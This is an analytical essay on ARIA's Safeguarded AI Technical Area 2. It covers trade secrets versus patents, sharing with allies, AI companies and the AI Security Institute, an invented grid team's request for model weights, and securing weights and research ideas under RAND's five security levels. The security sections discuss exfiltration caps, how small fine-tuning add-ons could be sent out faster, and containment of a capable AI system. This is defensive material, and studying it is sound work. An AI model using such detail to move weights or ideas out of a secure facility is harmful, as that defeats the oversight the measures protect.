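In 2024 ARIA wrote that much of TA2's research would "not be public by default" and that most patentable inventions should probably be trade secrets, although the organisation could file patents if it saw fit. An inventor usually has to choose between the two, because the patent office normally publishes an application after 18 months. In return, a patent gives a monopoly of up to 20 years. A trade secret has no time limit, but it ends when someone leaks it or works it out independently.

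The preference for trade secrets over patents was right for dual-use technology. A patent lets its owner sue people who copy the invention, but the threat of a lawsuit does not deter criminals or hostile states, and the published application shows them how the invention works. UK law also excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patents, so many of TA2's ideas might not have qualified.

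ARIA had the opposite rule for the open-source work in TA1. In the thesis, ARIA asked for permissive licences, open-access papers, and no patents unless the owner pledged not to use them aggressively. This would help people adopt the tools. ARIA also hoped that countries and companies would one day use the TA1 platform to check proofs about each other's AI systems, which would be harder if different parties held private rights to parts of it. TA3 teams could keep their products as ordinary private property.

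By 2025 ARIA had dropped its stated preference for trade secrets. It set no rule on intellectual property for TA2, although the work still had to take place in a secure environment. ARIA asked applicants how they would choose between patents and trade secrets, when they would release inventions openly in the public interest, and what licences they would offer.

ARIA's standard terms, which remained the default, would have given the board little guidance on when to publish, because they mainly cover ownership and money. ARIA explains that under these terms it gets some rights so that it can evaluate the results during the grant, and the recipient may not charge UK government bodies more than its other customers. The recipient also owes a small royalty if it licenses the technology to a foreign body, which could have discouraged the international sharing that ARIA wanted.

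A good application would have filled the gap with its own defaults, such as keeping trained models secret and publishing evidence of safety problems. It would also have set a date for reviewing each secret, because a method that is dangerous to publish in 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. Keeping it secret would then only prevent others from checking the work.

### Sharing with other countries, companies and the AI Security Institute

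ARIA required the organisation to be free to share information and form partnerships with private or government-backed bodies "if and only if" doing so fitted its mission. This did not oblige it to share anything. The 2024 documents were more specific about what foreign partners should receive, above all the information that systems need to work together safely.

For example, Britain and France exchange power through undersea cables. Suppose each country has a controller with a proof of safety, and each proof assumes that the other side responds slowly. If both controllers actually respond quickly, they could overreact to each other and cause a blackout, even though each proof is valid under its own assumptions. To prevent this, the two developers would have to share those assumptions, but not their model weights.

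ARIA suggested joint workshops, long visits, working groups and information-sharing agreements with countries whose citizens are exempt from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, under which the UK vets foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. These include the EU countries, the United States, Japan and several other allies, but not China. Favouring these countries is prudent for security but less helpful for reducing racing, since China is the main rival of the United States in AI. ARIA did not forbid cooperation with other countries, so a board could have gone further if it thought the mission required it.

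ARIA also asked about relations with leading AI companies, where safety information is harder to separate from commercial advantage. A method that makes a model reason more reliably about safety may well make it reason more reliably in general. Sharing such a method with only one company would have given that company a lead. Offering it to every company on the same terms would have been fairer but would have spread it much further.

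The obvious UK partner was the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a government body that tests advanced models. In 2024 ARIA planned to contribute to the institute's work on safety cases. GovAI defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. One such argument is that a model is too poor at hacking to increase the risk significantly. That argument would have become harder to make as TA2 copied more capable models.

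The board could have demanded a safety case before any release of weights and asked the institute to look for faults in it. A mathematical proof would have been only part of that case, which would also have needed to show that the formal model matched the real grid and that the recipient could not use the released system for other purposes. But ARIA asked only how applicants envisaged their relationship with the institute, so the organisation could have refused the institute access to its models or ended the arrangement if it became inconvenient.

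### A grid team asks for model weights

This example is invented, but its dates and milestones are ARIA's. A TA3 team is building a controller for a regional electricity grid. The controller is one of the two to four applications that ARIA chose in July 2026 to develop into full products, and the team must deliver it by the end of 2027. In September the team asks the TA2 entity for the weights of the model that checks the controller's plans.

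The team's argument is reasonable. In the thesis, ARIA suggested that some controllers could contain a fast verifier that checks their actions as they run. A grid operator would not want that check to depend on a connection to someone else's computers. Changes to the grid, such as households installing solar panels, can also make an old proof useless. ARIA's funding for TA2 stops in December, so the team cannot be sure that anyone there will be available to produce a new one.

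The board would be under pressure to agree, because ARIA had planned to judge TA2's technical success by benchmarks that the TA3 teams built. An unhappy grid team could make TA2 look like a failure just when it needed new backers. By then, the red teams would have been finished for a year.

The board should still refuse to hand over the full weights, because it is safer for the team to bring its model of the grid into TA2's secure facility and take away only the controller and the proof. ARIA intended the programme to work this way. If the controller needs its own verifier, TA2 can train a small one for that task alone and test whether anyone could retrain it for something else.

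That might take longer than three months, but the deadline allows for it because ARIA was willing to accept "real pilot deployments" instead of finished products. The team could run a pilot with human operators in charge while TA2 did the checking at its own site. The board could then decide about the small verifier in 2028, if TA2 had found money to continue.

Handing over the weights would fail the thesis's test, because the benefits of gaining a few months would not substantially exceed the permanent risk. Under the 2025 wording, the board would also have to consider the harm from waiting, such as a less reliable grid. The decision would be much closer if a pilot were impossible, or if anyone could already download a similar model.

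### Open-source code and outside scrutiny

Around the time of this imagined request, the TA2 entity was also due to take over maintenance of TA1's open-source code. Open-source maintainers discuss faults in public and accept changes from strangers, but TA2's researchers would have worked in secret. ARIA's list of releases included code, so on a literal reading every bug fix needed a review. The board could have exempted routine fixes, but some of them would have revealed what the secret models were doing when the software failed.

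The organisation would also have had a conflict of interest, because it would have maintained the proof checker used to check its own systems. Open code reduces this danger, since anyone can inspect the checker or keep a separate version. Even so, a different body should have maintained it, particularly if ARIA wanted other governments to rely on it.

Critics could object that secrecy weakens outside scrutiny. Outsiders cannot repeat experiments without access to the models. They also cannot tell whether a board withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. ARIA accepted part of this argument, at least for TA1.4, where it called an open approach "critical for facilitating justified trust" among the people involved and affected.

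ARIA could reply that its gatekeeper design lets outsiders check a controller's proof without seeing the AI system that found it. If the controller must also stay private, cryptography may help. ARIA funded a TA1.4 project on "privacy-preserving AI safety verification", led by Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham and Yang Zhang at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany. The organisation could also have published its release policy and let the AI Security Institute inspect what it kept secret.

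This is a good answer for finished controllers but a poor one for release decisions, because no proof can show that a model is too dangerous to publish or that the board weighed the risks honestly. For these decisions, the public would have had to rely on the board's members and whichever outsiders they chose to let in.

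## Security for model weights and research ideas

ARIA made "world-class cybersecurity" a condition of the award because the board's decisions about releases would have had little effect if outsiders could take the technology. The TA2 entity had to do its technical work in a secure environment, with "serious measures" against leaks of model weights and concrete algorithmic ideas, such as new methods for training a model or searching for a proof.

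### What ARIA asked for

ARIA also wanted the organisation to keep its most capable AI system contained during use. This is separate from preventing theft, and the calls set no standard for containment.

ARIA set no standard for preventing theft. It cited a report from the American research organisation RAND as an example of suitable measures, but did not say how many of those measures the Technical Area 2 organisation had to adopt. In one of its nine organisational questions, ARIA asked applicants what security they would need, how they would provide it and which parts of their work deserved special protection. It did not ask for a certificate or a test by outside experts.

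"World-class" security could mean security as good as other AI developers' or good enough to resist the world's best attackers, which are very different standards. ARIA also wrote that the organisation would need to "push the frontier" on security standards, which suggests that matching other AI developers would not have been enough.

ARIA had a good reason not to set a security level, because the protection needed depended on whether the winner fine-tuned a public model or a company's private one, and ARIA did not know which to expect. But it could have named the attackers that every applicant had to withstand. Without a shared list, a team that budgeted for defence against foreign states would have had less left for research than a rival that planned only for criminals, and reviewers would have struggled to compare the two.

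### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Sella Nevo and five colleagues based the levels on published evidence and interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
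|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers with no particular target | Encrypted weights, prompt software updates, a second step at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside reviews, a response team on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
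| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their routine operations | Isolated storage, specialised hardware, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

RAND recommended that leading developers start on eight measures immediately. They should write a security plan focused on weight theft, keep all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems, let fewer people use them, and make it harder to copy the weights through the software that accesses them. They should also watch for insider threats, build several layers of defence, hire outside experts to test those defences, and adopt confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer processes it. RAND thought most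 of these measures were feasible within about a year for a developer that prioritised them.

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought the missing measures might take five years to develop, probably with help from national security agencies. It did not price the levels, but it found that cost and effort rise steeply at higher levels. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

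The TA2 entity could have kept its models on an isolated network and let out only finished controllers and proofs. This would have been an advantage over the companies RAND had in mind, which must keep their models online for customers. One of RAND's options for SL3 is to cap the data that leaves the system, for example at 400 kilobytes an hour. A model of one terabyte, a typical size for a frontier model in 2024, would take about 285 years to transfer out at that rate. RAND advises a wide safety margin, because a compressed or partial copy may still be useful.

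The cap protects small files much less well, and TA2's most valuable files might have been small. Some kinds of fine-tuning leave the original model unchanged and store the changes in a separate add-on. If the original were public, only the add-on would be secret, and a thief could send out a 200-megabyte add-on in three weeks. A tighter cap would also delay legitimate work, since even at 400 kilobytes an hour a one-gigabyte proof would take more than three months to send to the grid operator who needed it. The organisation would have had to rely more on people inspecting what left the building.

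### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

RAND's 2024 report covers only model weights, although ARIA also cited it on securing research ideas. RAND left out model designs partly because they are harder to secure. A design takes up little space, and many engineers need to know it, so any of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere. Weights can stay on a server because most people who use a model never need access to the file.

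RAND did not publish a companion report on ideas until July 2026, more than nine months after TA2 applications closed. For that report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and proposed five levels of protection for ideas, matched to the same five kinds of attacker. They found that ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation can be enough to give one away. The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference.

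The main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At the second level, this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. The third level adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and at the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

Strict compartments would have damaged TA2's research. ARIA told applicants that the four technical objectives depended on one another and should not be tackled in isolation. A researcher who verifies plans has to know how colleagues built the world model and trained the controller. In a group of 30, most people would have needed to know most of the ideas. A few compartments might still have worked, for example around a single training method.

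ARIA also asked how applicants would use AI to speed up their own research. At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban AI coding assistants that run on another company's computers, because using them means sending code outside the organisation. The organisation could have run its own assistants, but these would have used some of its computing power and might have been worse.

A stolen idea is less immediately dangerous than a stolen model, because the thief still needs chips, data and skilled people to use it. But it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Its value fades as others discover the same idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing that language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, many of TA2's ideas would have needed strong protection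 for only a year or two.

### What £10.8m a year could pay for

The minimum budget of £10.8m a year had to cover research, computing, staff and security. Thirty researchers would have cost about £4.5m. Renting about 170 high-end AI chips all year, at an assumed £2 per chip per hour, would have cost another £3m. That would have left £3.3m for everything else, including managers, offices, lawyers and security.

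If half of that remainder had gone to security, the organisation could have paid for eight specialists at £120,000 each and had about £700,000 left for outside tests, monitoring software and secure rooms. Keeping one person on duty at all hours would have taken at least five of the eight, so the organisation would probably have hired an outside firm to watch its systems at night, which RAND allows at SL2.

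Being small and new would also have helped. At SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 50 people should have direct access to weights on an isolated network and no more than 20 should be able to copy them. A large company has to take access away from people to meet those limits, but a group of 30 researchers would already meet the 50-person limit. A new organisation also has no old systems to repair or forgotten copies of weights to find.

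On these figures, SL2 was realistic in the first year, and the organisation could have met most of SL3 for its weights during the second. Protecting its ideas to the same level would have been harder. The grant lasted only two years, so SL3 might have been in place for just the last few months. SL4 was not feasible because it needs specialised hardware and a security team with experience of resisting intelligence agencies, although the organisation could have adopted individual measures from it, such as isolated storage.

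Much richer organisations were not far ahead. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the AI security researcher Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This is an informed guess, because companies do not publish their levels. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger security for its model Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It aimed mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, a goal close to SL3.

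ARIA's demand to push the frontier therefore required TA2 to have better security than companies with billions of pounds, when even matching them would have strained its budget. A firm requirement to reach SL3 by a set date would have been more useful. It would have protected TA2 against criminals and most insiders, and applicants could have estimated its cost.

Applicants might have been able to do more with government help. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information, describes a joint research programme on protecting model weights, run by the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and ARIA's sponsoring department. TA2 would have been a natural place to test the programme's results, but applicants had to plan without help from these bodies because ARIA did not offer any.

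### Other people's models and computers

A company sharing a private base model would probably have demanded security at least as good as its own, and might have refused a new organisation still at SL2. The sensible plan was to start with public models, since RAND sees no value in guarding copies of them, and to ask for a private model only after outside experts had tested the organisation's defences.

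If the company had instead kept the weights and let TA2 fine-tune them remotely, the weights would have been well protected. But the company would have received TA2's training data and could have watched each experiment, which would have revealed many of TA2's ideas.

Renting computers raises a similar problem. RAND accepts ordinary cloud services at SL2 and thinks small organisations are usually safer with an established provider than with systems they build themselves. At SL3 it calls for a dedicated network, machines not shared with other organisations, and no outside service with access to the weights. Such machines cost more, and the organisation would have had to pay for them even when they were idle.

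Using the AI Research Resource would have saved money, but many research groups share its supercomputers, so they would have met SL3 only if their operators had set aside a separate section for TA2. Universities run the two main machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. ARIA asked applicants how they would work with the resource, even though it had barred universities from hosting TA2 partly because it doubted their security.

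### Staff, visitors and foreign partners

ARIA wanted top researchers from around the world, long visits from foreign colleagues and regular meetings with the programme's other teams, any of which could lead to research ideas leaking. At the third security level proposed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an organisation would screen new employees, monitor how staff use their computers and ban personal devices for research. The fourth level adds strict rules on foreign travel and checks on what staff publish or post online, and allows remote work only from approved places. The fifth allows no remote work on the protected ideas and includes on-site living quarters.

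A non-profit that could not match AI companies' pay would have struggled to recruit under the fourth level's requirements. Researchers build careers on papers and conference talks, and this job would already have limited both. The third level is easier to justify to candidates because defence contractors and other employers that do sensitive work operate in much the same way.

The fifth level would also have excluded many of the people ARIA hoped to attract, because it requires staff to have a security clearance or an equivalent. In the UK, the usual clearance for secret material requires a sponsor and normally five years' residence, so a researcher who had just moved from Canada would not normally qualify.

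Foreign partnerships were easier to reconcile with security, because partners mainly needed the assumptions behind a safety proof rather than the models. The organisation could have received visitors in separate offices and given them documents already cleared for release. Staff would also have needed training in what they could discuss, since they could still have revealed too much in conversation. ARIA's preference for countries whose citizens are exempt from UK academic vetting would not have removed this risk, since an exemption shows only that the government does not routinely check that person.

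At the initial screening in both phases, ARIA verified applicants' identities and reviewed national security risks and conflicts of interest. It planned further due diligence on the winner before signing, but did not publish what would count as an unacceptable risk. These checks were worthwhile but came too early to cover most of the people who mattered, because the winner would have hired much of its staff and found some of its backers after the award. ARIA could have required the winner to repeat the checks for every new employee and funder.

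ARIA was also relaxed about the security plans in the applications, applying the same publishing and sharing rules to them as to the other organisational answers. Sharing general principles does little harm, but RAND recommends keeping the sensitive details of a security system secret at SL4.

The largest loss of ideas might have come when ARIA's money ran out at the end of 2027. Without a new backer, all the organisation's researchers would have left within a few months, many of them probably for AI companies, taking what they knew with them. Somebody would also have had to guard or delete the models after the security team left. ARIA asked applicants how they would find long-term funding, but not how they would close the organisation safely if they found none.
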